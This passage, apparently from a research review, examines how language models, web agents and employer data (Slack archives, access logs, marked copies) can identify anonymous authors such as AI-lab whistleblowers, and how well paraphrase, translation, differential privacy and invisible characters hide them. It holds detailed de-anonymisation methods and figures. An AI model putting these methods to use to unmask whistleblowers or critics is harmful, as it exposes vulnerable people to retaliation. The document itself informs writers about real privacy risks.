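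4. Calibrate: the system attaches a confidence score to each match and discards those below a threshold.

In the main test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. The web agent had searched in the opposite direction, from an account to a person. A company could use the main test's approach to check whether a particular employee runs a pseudonymous account.

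For comparison, the researchers adapted a well-known older method. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. The adapted version describes each person by a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. It gives each attribute a weight

w = 1 ÷ log(1 + c)

where c is the number of people who have it. The similarity of two profiles is the total weight of the attributes they share, divided by the total weight of all the attributes that appear in either. With this formula, a programming language that 10 people mention counts nearly four times as much as one that 10,000 people mention.

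The researchers then measured recall at three levels of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning (high effort) | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The older method needs matching details in both profiles, but people seldom describe themselves in the same terms on two sites. Embeddings handle different wording much better. They often rank the right person near the top of the list but are bad at showing when the top match is wrong, so recall drops sharply at 99% precision. The reasoning stage largely fixes this problem. It used GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, so an investigator with a current model could probably do better on the same data.

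### Large crowds and missing authors

A bigger candidate pool makes the search harder, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 82% with 100 candidates, 68% with 1,000 and 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, where N is the number of candidates:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about 9 percentage points. Extending the line to a million candidates gives a recall of about 45%, but this is a guess, because nobody tested a pool that large. Hiding in a large crowd evidently protects people much less than one might hope, at least if they have revealed as much as these users had.

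The amount a person reveals has a stronger effect. In another test, the researchers tried to match the activity of 9,781 Reddit users across a large general film forum and smaller ones, using only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who writes a single careful report is closer to the first group than someone who keeps a pseudonymous account for years.

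In the LinkedIn and film tests, the right person was always somewhere in the database, but a real database, like a list of suspects, may leave the author out. Let π be the share of cases in which the author is in the database. In those cases, let T be the share in which the system names the right person and M the share in which it names the wrong one. Let F be the share of the other cases in which it names anybody at all. Then

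precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 50%, M is 3% and F is 1%. If the author is always in the database, precision is 94%. It falls to 81% if the author is there in one case out of ten, and to 33% if the author is there in one case out of a hundred. So even if a system seems reliable in a test, most of the people it identifies can be innocent when the investigator searches a database that is unlikely to contain the author.

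A system can compensate by naming fewer people. The researchers tested this on Reddit users, splitting each user's comments into an earlier and a later profile, with at least 100 comments in each and a year's gap between them. They calculated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match in the database, the system could find about 9% of those matches while 90% of the matches it named would be correct.

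### How far the test cases resemble real ones

Lermen and colleagues can only score their system on people whose identities they know. They point out that somebody who links a Hacker News account to their LinkedIn profile probably never cared much about staying anonymous, and may have written more freely as a result. Two halves of one person's Reddit history are also more alike than a main account and a secret one would be. They conclude that their figures may overstate recall.

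They are less worried about wrong guesses, arguing that a well-calibrated system should not make more of them on ordinary users than on the people in the tests. Even if that is right, precision could fall. The web agent gave a wrong name in 7% of cases. If it did the same with more careful users but correctly identified only 10% of them, its precision would drop from 90% to about 57%. The investigator could raise the threshold to regain some precision, but would then identify even fewer people.

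The ICML reviews largely avoid this problem. The test covered thousands of reviewers who expected anonymity and wrote for a real purpose, rather than people who had volunteered their identities. They are a narrow group, though, and nearly all of them publish research.

### Style cues and content cues

Lermen and colleagues describe semantic content as "the primary signal" their system uses to identify people. The system can also note a person's writing style in the extraction stage, but their film test used only opinions about films. A whistleblower who disguised their style but kept every detail of their career in a report would gain little against a system like this.

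Naming from memory involves both kinds of cue, and they are hard to separate. Desai and colleagues tested how far topic alone could explain their results. They took 34 new papers on language technology that a detector had labelled as human-written, and asked Opus 5.5 to name one senior and one junior researcher who worked on each paper's topic. Opus named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given only five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who had written the paper, it named one for 76%.

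The content of an abstract alone can thus identify a research group about half the time. The test was lenient, since Opus could name two people and any co-author counted. The full text adds content as well as style, including the methods and the earlier work cited, so the rise from 53% to 76% can't be attributed to style alone. With only 34 papers, the percentages are rough.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) also used only titles and abstracts. In early trials, models that could name anyone gave sparse and inconsistent answers, so Gloire and Mitra gave them five plausible candidates for each paper. They then built a list of suspects, adding names until the model's combined confidence in them reached a chosen level. An employer might find such a list more useful than a single name, because the employer could check each person by other means.

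A peer review is more like a whistleblower's report than a paper is, because it is about someone else's work. Desai and colleagues asked Opus to identify reviewers, and it was right for 2% of reviews when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and for 28% when given the review itself. Knowing the subject helped very little, so the model must have used something in the reviewers' own text.

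Some reviews had an obvious clue in their content because the reviewer cited their own papers. Fable named 80% of the reviewers who did so in the public reviews, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation. The ethics approval did not cover checking for self-citations in the ICML set, so nobody knows how common they were there, and they may account for some of the 55%.

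In other cases the clues were subtler. One reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, who had signed the published review, described themselves in it as primarily a wellbeing researcher. Fable named the right person with 27% confidence. According to its explanation, that description and a specialist argument about income and happiness left only a few candidates, and it chose between them using the British spelling and slightly non-native grammar. If this is how the model arrived at the name, neither the content nor the style alone would have been enough.

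Such explanations may not reflect how the model arrived at the name. When Piper asked the models for their reasons, she often got "absolute nonsense", such as a claim that effective altruists are known for loving the film she had reviewed. Desai and colleagues checked factual claims in the explanations that four other models gave for the ICML reviews, and found outside support for 96% of those they could assess. This suggests that models invent facts less often than Piper's experience implies, but a model can still give a true fact that had nothing to do with its answer. The researchers also found that Fable tended to comment on technical reasoning and earlier research when its answers were correct, and on the format of the review when they were wrong. This fits the idea that content matters a lot, though these comments may not reflect how Fable reached its answers either.

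The jiu-jitsu test is still the best hint that style alone can identify an author, but it covered only one person and its result was unstable. For now, a cautious writer should assume that both style and content can help identify them. Rewriting a text with another model makes identification less accurate but leaves many of the content cues in place.

### Who at a lab is exposed

Neither Desai and colleagues nor Lermen and colleagues tested whistleblower reports or any other internal company documents. Both mention whistleblowers among the people their findings could endanger, but we can only infer how far the results apply to AI labs.

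The labs' research staff are the closest match to the ICML reviewers. A model's training data probably includes public writing by many safety researchers, as it does for the reviewers. If one of these researchers sent in a few unsigned pages of technical criticism about a model evaluation, the text would be much like a peer review, and a success rate of roughly 55% in identifying the writer would not be surprising.

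That rate could be lower for a whistleblower's report. A report about a manager's decision contains less technical argument than a review, and a lawyer may have edited it. A public model also has no information about private meetings, so details that would identify the writer to a colleague may not help it. But the report will usually reveal which lab it came from, so anyone trying to identify the writer can discard the names of people who don't work there. The researchers' scoring did not allow for this. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

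Employees who have published almost nothing currently face almost no risk of being named from a model's memory. Fable named none of the ICML reviewers who were unfamiliar to it, and Opus 5.5 named none of the unfamiliar writers who wrote 91 stories. At a lab, this group probably includes many engineers, recruiters, security staff and managers. A web agent could still find some of them if they mentioned enough about their careers and had a matching LinkedIn page or staff biography, but a report that describes only what happened gives the agent little to search for.

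If a whistleblower has published nothing, suspicion may fall on someone else. The models that failed to identify Piper's friends named other people in the same circle. If an unpublished engineer reports a failed safety test, a model might name a well-known colleague who uses similar vocabulary and has complained in public about similar things. With a model like Fable, the stated confidence would probably be low, but not every investigator will look at it.

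Piper predicted in April that within a year or two, a company would be able to paste an anonymous review by a former employee into an AI model and learn who wrote it. This may already be possible for employees with a lot of public writing. For other employees, public models lack writing samples, but an employer can supply them.

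## What can an employer do that an outsider cannot?

Unlike an outsider, an employer can give a model samples of writing by staff who have never published anything. It also has access logs, and it usually knows, or can quickly find out, who knew the fact that a report discloses.

An employer often needs no technology to list the people who knew about the events in a whistleblower's report. If the report describes a meeting at which a manager cancelled a safety test, the manager remembers who was in the room. The list grows if some of them told their teams, but it still covers only a tiny fraction of the company's employees.

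An employer has a large archive of its employees' writing. Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* cites former employees who said that everyone at OpenAI, a company of 3,000 people, constantly used Slack to discuss their work. Someone who sends 30 messages of 15 words every working day writes about 100,000 words a year, slightly more than Mosteller and Wallace had of Hamilton's writing. The company also has the same person's emails, design documents and performance reviews, some of which are closer in style to a formal complaint.

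Each internal fact that a report mentions makes access logs more useful. Suppose that 200 of 3,000 employees opened a test result and 150 opened the notes from the meeting about it. If the two groups were unrelated, only about 10 people would have opened both (200 × 150 ÷ 3,000). The overlap would be larger in practice because people who work together open the same files, but a third or fourth fact would shrink it again.

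But the logs don't show who heard the news at lunch or read it on a colleague's screen, and being in a Slack channel doesn't prove that a person read a particular message.

### OpenAI's leak-finding tool

In February 2026 The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI searches such records with a custom version of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises the report. The security team reportedly pastes news articles about OpenAI's internal affairs into this version, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

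As described, the tool matches content and access and doesn't compare writing styles. This suits a news article, since the journalist chose most of the words. If the security team had an anonymous report in the employee's own words, it could add a style comparison fairly easily, because the tool can reportedly already read the messages needed for one. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done so, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever helped catch anyone.

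The Decoder suggests that the tool may be related to a data-analysis agent that OpenAI engineers have presented publicly. Employees ask that agent questions in ordinary language, and it draws on Slack messages and Google Docs. If the guess is right, other companies with a similar internal assistant could search for leakers without building much more.

### Matching a report to samples of staff writing

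When Desai and colleagues had models name authors from memory, the models failed on people whose writing they didn't know. A model doesn't need to know the person if it has writing samples to compare. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang, 2026) presents DAS, a system that takes one anonymous text and looks for others by the same author. (These are not the Zhang and Zhang who searched the web to find out who wrote news articles.) Nearly every message at a company has a name on it, so a match there would usually give an investigator a suspect.

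DAS first uses embeddings to select the texts most similar to the anonymous one (2,000 in its main test). It then shuffles them into groups of 10, and a language model picks the two in each group that most likely share an author with the anonymous text. DAS regroups the chosen texts and repeats the process, narrowing the 2,000 texts to 400, then 80, then 16.

In the first round, the winner of each group gets two points and the runner-up gets one. Each later round is worth five times as much as the one before, so a text that wins all three of its groups gets 2 + 10 + 50 = 62 points. The researchers ran the tournament five times, reshuffling the texts each time, and added up the points, which gives the right text another chance if the model wrongly eliminates it once. Each tournament took two or three minutes and cost about $1.

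The researchers tried DAS on four kinds of text. In the small tests, they mixed the author's other texts with those of one or four other people and checked whether DAS ranked a text by the right author first. In the large tests, DAS searched a whole collection, and the researchers counted a search as successful if any other text by the same author ranked in the top 5 or top 20.

| Texts | 2 authors, first choice | 5 authors, first choice | Whole collection, top 5 | Whole collection, top 20 |
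|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 85% | 80% | 74% | 88% |
| Blog posts | 95% | 75% | 74% | 94% |
| Research papers | 93% | 60% | 66% | 92% |
| Peer reviews | – | – | 28% | 44% |

The peer reviews came from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and nobody outside it knows who wrote them. To check the system's results, nine reviewers submitted 25 of their own reviews and reported whether it had found others they wrote. The system's top five results included another review by the same person for only 7 of the 25, but five reviews picked at random would almost never include one.

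The emails matter most for a whistleblower. They come from Enron, an American energy company, and investigators released them after it collapsed in 2001. The test used 50 emails by each of 174 people. DAS did well on them even though they averaged fewer than 200 words, but the large test was lenient. Each author had 49 other emails for the system to find, so a random list of 20 would include at least one about 11% of the time. The small tests probably used very few emails, since every success rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 cases.

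The researchers also told the model to pay attention to greetings, sign-offs and changes of topic. An anonymous report has no sign-off, and its author won't be writing about the same gas contract as in last week's email, so DAS would probably do worse on a real report than on these emails. But it used language models that are now long out of date. In the five-author test on research papers, accuracy rose from 60% to 93% when the researchers switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

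### Testing one suspect

An employer who suspects a particular person only needs to check whether that person wrote the text. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) points out that this takes less computing than choosing among several authors, and that companies might therefore be able to run a separate neural network for every email sender, to check whether that person really wrote an email. Nothing technical would prevent a company from running the same network on an anonymous complaint.

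Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang, who ran the earlier experiment with news articles, measured how much the number of samples matters. Their method, SALA, first computes simple statistics for each text, such as average word length, sentence length, the number of punctuation marks and the share of words that occur only once. A language model, GPT-4.1 in their tests, then uses these statistics and a short description of each writer's style to estimate how likely it is that the same person wrote both texts.

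The suspect wrote half of the test articles, and other people wrote the rest. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| Samples of the suspect's writing | F1, one suspect | F1, three suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

With 10 samples, SALA scored 0.67, which by the usual definition of F1 is no better than a program that answered "yes" to every article. It improved a lot with more samples, up to about 300. Almost any employer could collect that many samples of a private person's writing, but few outsiders could. The statistics also mattered, since the same language model without them scored only 0.68 with 500 samples.

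With ten suspects and 500 samples each, F1 fell to 0.36. Without a list of suspects, SALA had to search a database of possible authors, and its top result was correct for only 7.8% of articles. So in these tests, a long record of someone's writing helped mainly when the investigator had already narrowed down the suspects.

A list of names can't replace samples of each person's writing. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, gave three small open models a blog post and a list of labels for the possible authors. With 3 candidates, the best model was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With 15, it was right 8% of the time, compared with 7%. The models also tended to concentrate their guesses on a few candidates. Accuracy rose when the researchers added one sample of each person's writing. A private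 employee's name is also just a label to a model that has never seen that person's writing, so a manager who enters a complaint and five names may get an answer that reflects only the model's preference for certain names.

No published study has measured how well anyone can identify an author inside an AI lab. The Enron emails are the closest public substitute, because they are real messages from a single company. But they are more than 20 years old, and senior managers wrote most of them. The authorship tests that used them also compared emails only with other emails, not chat messages with a formal report.

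### How much of the work the access list does

A likelihood ratio makes it possible to compare the contribution of style with that of the access list. Suppose that a style comparison gives a ratio of 20 for one employee, and that everyone in the candidate pool was equally likely to be the author beforehand. If L is the likelihood ratio and N is the number of people in the pool, the probability that she wrote the report is

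p = L ÷ (L + N − 1)

In effect, she counts 20 times and each of the others counts once.

| Candidate pool | Probability before the comparison | Probability after it | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff | 0.03% | 0.7% | 2,999 |
| 40 people with access | 2.5% | 34% | 39 |
| 5 people with access | 20% | 83% | 4 |

Reducing the pool from 3,000 to 40 multiplies the odds that she is the author by 77, and reducing it to five multiplies them by 750. Style multiplies them by 20 in each case. The access list therefore raises the odds more than style does, but even a list of five leaves each person with a 20% chance, and style can then single out one of them.

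The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and the tests above suggest somewhat lower values. DAS was right about 80% of the time among five Enron authors, which corresponds to a ratio of about 16, and 85% of the time with two authors, which corresponds to only about 6. If SALA's best result came from equal precision and recall, its "yes" answers had a ratio of about 5, which would make a suspect among five people 55% likely to be the author. Current models could do considerably better, but a mismatch between chat messages and a formal report would lower the ratio.

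The formula also assumes that the author is in the pool. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the report came from someone who heard the news in conversation and never opened the file. With a ratio of 20, the probability that the suspect on the five-person list wrote the report is then 69% instead of 83%.

### Marked copies

An employer also controls the documents that staff receive, so it can send each person a slightly different copy and see which one leaks. The Intercept (2022) describes a method that Elon Musk says Tesla used in 2008, after a letter about the company's cash reserves reached a blog. Each sentence in an email is followed by either one space, which stands for 0, or two, which stand for 1. Together, the spaces form a binary number that identifies the recipient.

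Each added sentence doubles the number of possible copies. Nine sentences allow 512, more than enough for Tesla, which reportedly had fewer than 400 employees at the time. Twelve sentences allow 4,096, enough for a company of 3,000. An email to a group address can carry such marks too, because the sender could change the group's members between messages so that each copy reaches only one person.

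Retyping a document removes marks in the spacing or font, but not differences in wording. According to an account The Intercept cites, Musk also sent out an email with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. The plan failed when Tesla's top lawyer apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Staff could then compare it with theirs, or leak the lawyer's version instead.

A company can go further and give one suspect a false or unique fact, such as a product feature that doesn't exist. A journalist who paraphrases everything would still expose the source by mentioning that fact. Confirming it with a second person is a sensible precaution, but asking about it can alert the company.

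When it works, a marked copy is much stronger evidence than writing style, because nobody else should have the same text. But it only identifies which copy leaked, and the recipient may not have leaked it. They may have forwarded the email or left it on a printer, or somebody may have photographed their screen.

It is also hard to know how often companies catch people this way. Musk's story about the spaces conflicts with other accounts. According to a 2015 biography, he retyped the leaked letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a document of about the same size. Two news outlets reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier. The only certain fact is that a Tesla employee apologised for the letter four days after it appeared.

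### How suspicion falls on the wrong person

Colleagues often write alike because they use the same templates, edit each other's documents and pick up each other's phrases. In the calculation above, the other four people each had a ratio of 1, as if the report resembled their writing no more than a typical employee's. If one of them writes much like the suspect and also has a ratio of 20, each of the two has a 47% probability (20 ÷ 43) of having written the report. An investigator who tested only the first suspect would still believe the figure was 83%.

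Content is no better at separating people who do the same work. In Gloire and Mitra's tests on papers, when the other four candidates worked in unrelated fields, the model's list of suspects averaged 1.8 names and included the true author 84% of the time. When they were close specialists in the same field, the lists averaged 2.8 names but included the author only about 51% of the time, compared with 56% for random lists of that length. The model did beat chance when the specialists were chosen a different way, so the result depends on how similar the candidates are, and members of one evaluation team are likely to be very similar.

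People's hunches may be worse. In the same study, 20 graduate researchers read papers from their field and tried to pick each paper's author from five candidates. They were right 11% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They didn't know the candidates personally, as colleagues would, but the result is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a report "sounds like" somebody.

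A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the style comparison gives a ratio of 20, but a factor of five comes from the evaluation team's jargon, which would match anyone on the team. If the access log has already narrowed the pool to five members of that team, the jargon doesn't help identify which of them wrote the report. The ratio should then be 4, which gives the suspect a 50% probability of being the author.

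The same problem affects less formal reasoning. A manager may treat three clues as separate evidence that an employee wrote the report: she opened the test results, she complained about the test in a meeting, and the report uses her favourite terms. But all three may be true just because she ran the test, in which case they would be just as true if a teammate had written the report.

The number a program reports may also be wrong. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) explain in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that the leading programs' scores can rank matches from weak to strong but cannot be read as likelihood ratios. Long or repetitive texts, for example, can make the evidence look stronger than it is. To correct for this, analysts calibrate the scores. They run the program on many pairs of texts whose authors they know, see how often pairs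 with a given score share an author, and adjust the scores to fit.

The known pairs should resemble the case, which is a serious obstacle for an outside expert who needs, say, a large collection of threatening letters. An employer could build thousands of pairs from its own staff's memos and messages. Barlow and colleagues also developed a correction that needs no known pairs. In tests on 15 collections, including emails and chat logs, it beat the usual calibration about 45% of the time. But a manager who asks a chatbot for a percentage will probably use neither method, and may treat the answer as calibrated.

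Somebody could also frame a colleague by imitating their style, but programs built to compare texts seem harder to fool than the general model that Desai and colleagues tested. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite a text in the style of different people, using samples of their Enron emails, chat messages or tweets. They tested the imitations with six verification programs, which generally did not accept them as the target's own work. Some programs rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated.

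GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Zeng and Nini used only simple prompts and one source text for each kind of writing. A newer model, or one trained on the victim's messages, might produce better forgeries. Still, their results suggest that an employer is less likely to fall for a forgery if it uses a specialised program to compare the text with real samples than if it asks a general model who wrote it.

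A company can open an investigation or take someone off a project because of a suspicion, while an expert in court would have to show that the method was valid and calibrated before anyone relied on its result. Senior people sometimes get personally involved in the search, as the chief executive of Barclays did in 2016 when he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter. If a company punished someone every time a well-calibrated test gave an 83% probability that they were the author, it would punish an innocent person in about one case out of six. At 34%, it would be wrong in about two cases out of three.

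A company can dismiss employees with little explanation, as OpenAI did in October 2026, though those dismissals apparently did not involve writing style. In a post that Forlini quoted, Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang warned the remaining staff that they could be next "without being told why". An employee who doesn't know that a style comparison led to her dismissal cannot challenge it by pointing out that a colleague writes the same way.

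## Does rewriting a text hide its author?

An employee who fears that her writing will identify her can rewrite her report before she sends it, keeping its meaning but making its author harder to identify. Researchers call this authorship obfuscation. It can work well against programs that measure only style, but it works less well against the newest language models, which also use what the text says. An employer who anticipates obfuscation can also recover some of what it hides.

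### Disguising style by hand

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt published the best-known experiment, *Adversarial Stylometry*, in 2012. They asked volunteers to write one passage in a disguised style and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The volunteers were not professional writers and knew nothing about stylometry, but the programs of the time were only about as accurate as random guessing on their disguised passages. The imitations succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the program.

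The volunteers only had to keep this up for short passages. A whistleblower's report may run to several pages, and its author may be frightened or angry while writing it, so old writing habits could easily return.

### Round-trip translation

An easier method is to have a program translate the text into another language and back, in the hope that its word choices will replace the author's. Brennan and colleagues found that the translation services of the time hid authors poorly. But in *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) translated one writing sample into German and back, and a standard attribution program then named the wrong author from a group of 17.

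In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) found that translating Eric Hughes's privacy essay *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* from English to Spanish to German and back did not hide its author. Dilworth disguised the essay in several ways and used Burrows's Delta to measure how far each version was from known writing by Hughes, John Gilmore and Timothy May. The translated version was 0.96 from the nearest of Hughes's other texts and 1.33 from the nearest text by May, so Hughes was still identified as the author.

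This test used only one essay and three candidate authors, and Dilworth made identification easier by leaving the original essay among Hughes's known writings. Judging by the distances, the program would probably still have chosen Hughes without it.

### Paraphrase by a language model

A language model can rewrite a report more fluently than a chain of translations can. In Wang's tests, a simple prompt to "write differently" reduced the accuracy of attribution programs to nearly chance. Open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) hid authors better than the far larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

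Desai and colleagues tested paraphrasing against much stronger author-identification systems. They told Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite each text twice, making the author's style less identifiable but keeping the content and meaning. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors, and the researchers averaged the results for the two rewrites. These are the figures for Opus.

| Kind of text | Original | Rewritten | Share of accuracy that survived |
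|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 81% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

Argon's accuracy on private reviews also fell, from about 41% to 15%. On papers, its accuracy fell from 31.7% to 25.0%, a larger drop than Opus's.

The rewrites were supposed to keep the content, so the drop in correct answers shows roughly how much a model had relied on wording. The measure is only rough because a rewrite can also lose content by accident. About three-fifths of Opus's correct answers for private reviews apparently depended on wording, compared with only about a tenth for papers.

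A technical complaint is more like a review than a paper, so the table's first row, on private reviews, is the most encouraging for a whistleblower. But only six people wrote those reviews. For the public reviews, which came from far more people, author identification was still 71% as accurate after rewriting as before. The researchers also did not test the rewritten texts on Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in their tests.

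### Why some authors remain identifiable

Rewriting did little to hide well-known writers. Of the 34 stories by writers Opus rated as very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterward. A paraphrase changes the sentences but keeps the plot, the order of events and the details the writer chose to include. A model trained on a lot of someone's work has probably learned these habits too, so it can identify the writer without the original wording.

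A rewritten research paper likewise keeps its method, its results and the earlier work it discusses. If a safety researcher has argued in public for years that a certain kind of test is unreliable, and she makes that argument in a complaint, it would still be there after a model had changed every sentence. Deleting her old posts wouldn't help against existing models, which were already trained on them.

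One result seems to suggest that rewriting hides authors much better than this. The models named the reviewers for only 1% to 4% of the public reviews that a detector had labelled as written by AI. Fable named the reviewer for 3.5% of these, compared with 45% of the reviews labelled as human.

But these were different reviews by different people, whereas the paraphrasing test compared the same texts before and after paraphrasing. Some reviewers may have asked a model to write the whole review, in which case the text never contained much of their own thinking. These reviewers may also have been less familiar to the models used to identify them.

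The prompt's request for a human author is another reason for doubt. In a follow-up test, about half of Fable's replies that named nobody for a public review said that AI had written the review or helped to write it. Such replies don't show whether Fable could have identified the person behind the text.

A whistleblower who drafts her own report and has a model polish it produces a mixture of human and AI writing, unlike a reviewer who has a model write the whole review. Fable named the reviewers for 24% of the public reviews that the detector labelled as such a mixture.

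### Borrowing a persona

A model can also rewrite a text in somebody else's voice. Dilworth had a small model invent a person of random age, gender, education and nationality, and rewrite Hughes's essay as that person. The program still identified Hughes as the author. If the original essay had not been among his known writings, the result would have been very close, with his nearest remaining text 1.310 away and May's nearest 1.316. But Wang found that adding a persona to the instructions often made the disguise worse.

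A persona can also introduce misleading clues. Dilworth noticed that the model adopted a Brazilian persona more often than any other. If a report from a small team contained phrases typical of Portuguese speakers, readers might suspect the team's only Brazilian.

### A formal guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a randomised rewriting process would produce any given output with similar probability from any two original texts, so the output reveals little about which one went in. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how similar the probabilities must be, and a lower ε gives more privacy but requires more random word choices, which destroy more of the meaning. For two original texts x and x′ and an output y, the guarantee is

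P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′)

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on posts by 10 bloggers. On the original posts, a trained attribution program had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.66. With ε set to 25, the score fell to 0.07, but the rewritten posts were unreadable. With ε set to 100, the score was 0.58, so most of the protection was gone, and posts could still lose most of their meaning. One post that discussed an article, continued an earlier argument and asked for design ideas became a single sentence about looking for new designs.

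Even ε = 25 is a very weak guarantee. It allows one original text to be up to e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as another to have produced the output. The guarantee contributed almost nothing to hiding the bloggers at that setting. They were hard to identify because the process had ruined their posts.

### Rewriting the habits that identify someone

A model can focus on changing the habits that identify a particular writer rather than changing everything. Zhang and Zhang built the SALA system to compare a text with samples of a suspect's writing, then adapted it to guide rewriting. SALA lists the features that pointed most strongly to the author, such as long sentences or specialist terms, and a model rewrites the text to change them.

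| Attack | Original | Plain paraphrase | Guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspect, 500 writing samples (F1) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| No list of suspects (author in the top three) | 15.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Plain paraphrase worked well against an attacker who had to search for suspects, but poorly against one who already had a suspect and hundreds of writing samples, as employers usually do. Guided rewriting worked much better against the second kind of attacker, bringing F1 below the 0.67 that a program could get by answering "yes" every time.

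However, the same system guided the rewriting and tested it, so the rewriting targeted exactly the features the attacker would use. Zhang and Zhang did not test an attacker who knew about the rewriting and had adapted to it. They checked that the meaning had survived by comparing embeddings, which could easily miss a wrong date or missing number.

Khan and colleagues tested their rewriting method against an attacker who knew about it. A small model reads five samples of a person's writing and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites the person's text to suppress those habits. On Google reviews by nine people, rewriting lowered the attribution program's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.21. When the researchers retrained the program on rewritten reviews, its score rose to 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.11.

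An employer could copy this attack by running each suspect's emails through a similar rewriting program and comparing the results with the whistleblower's report. The employer wouldn't need to know exactly which program the whistleblower had used, though a close match would presumably help.

The description of the person's habits made little difference to privacy. When the researchers asked the model only for a neutral style, F1 was 0.24 for the bloggers and 0.23 for the reviewers, compared with 0.26 and 0.21 for the full method. A whistleblower therefore probably gains little privacy from giving a model samples of her own writing.

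Even a careful rewrite can soften what someone meant. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a blogger's "article on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". If a model softened a whistleblower's report in the same way, it might change "hid the result" to "did not highlight the result", which would remove the allegation.

An attacker might also try to reverse the disguise. Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, had models alternately hide and imitate writers' styles. Hiding was generally more effective, but over repeated cycles the imitation gradually restored some of the original style. An employer should be wary of using a restored text as evidence, because a model that has samples of a suspect's writing could presumably give anyone's report that suspect's style.

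### Invisible characters

In Dilworth's experiment, only changes to individual characters made the program choose the wrong author. Dilworth put invisible characters inside almost every word, replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and changed American spellings to British. The text still looked nearly normal on a screen, but the program probably recognised hardly any of the 100 common words it was meant to count.

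Adding invisible characters and lookalike letters is the weakest defence against an attacker who knows about it. Dilworth did not test it against such an attacker, but acknowledges that routine text cleaning can strip out the invisible characters and convert the lookalike letters. Retyping the report would also remove them. Software can easily find the unusual characters, and an employer who found them would know that the writer had tried to hide.

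### One report or many posts

Rewriting each post separately is not enough to hide someone who runs a pseudonymous account, because traces of style too slight to identify an author from one post can add up over many. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, therefore tried to disguise a whole collection of posts at once.

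Their program summarises each post and has a language model write several new versions from the summary. It discards the half closest in style to the original. From the rest, it chooses a version of each post so that one set of the person's posts looks less like another set of theirs and more like other users' posts.

The researchers tested this with 250 accounts, using an attribution program to match one set of rewritten posts to another from the same account. With one Reddit post in each set, the right account was among the program's top eight candidates 2.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With 16 blog posts in each set, the rate rose to 61%. Two earlier methods that rewrite posts one at a time hid accounts less well, with rates of 84% and 94%. Rewriting may therefore protect someone who sends a single report much better than someone who posts for years.

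Another test was closer to an employer's situation because the attacker could compare the disguised text with original writing. The researchers rewrote journalists' tweets and compared them with the same journalists' original news articles, then rewrote the articles and compared them with the original tweets. The attacker's first guess was right only about 1% to 2% of the time, though matching tweets to articles is hard even without a disguise.

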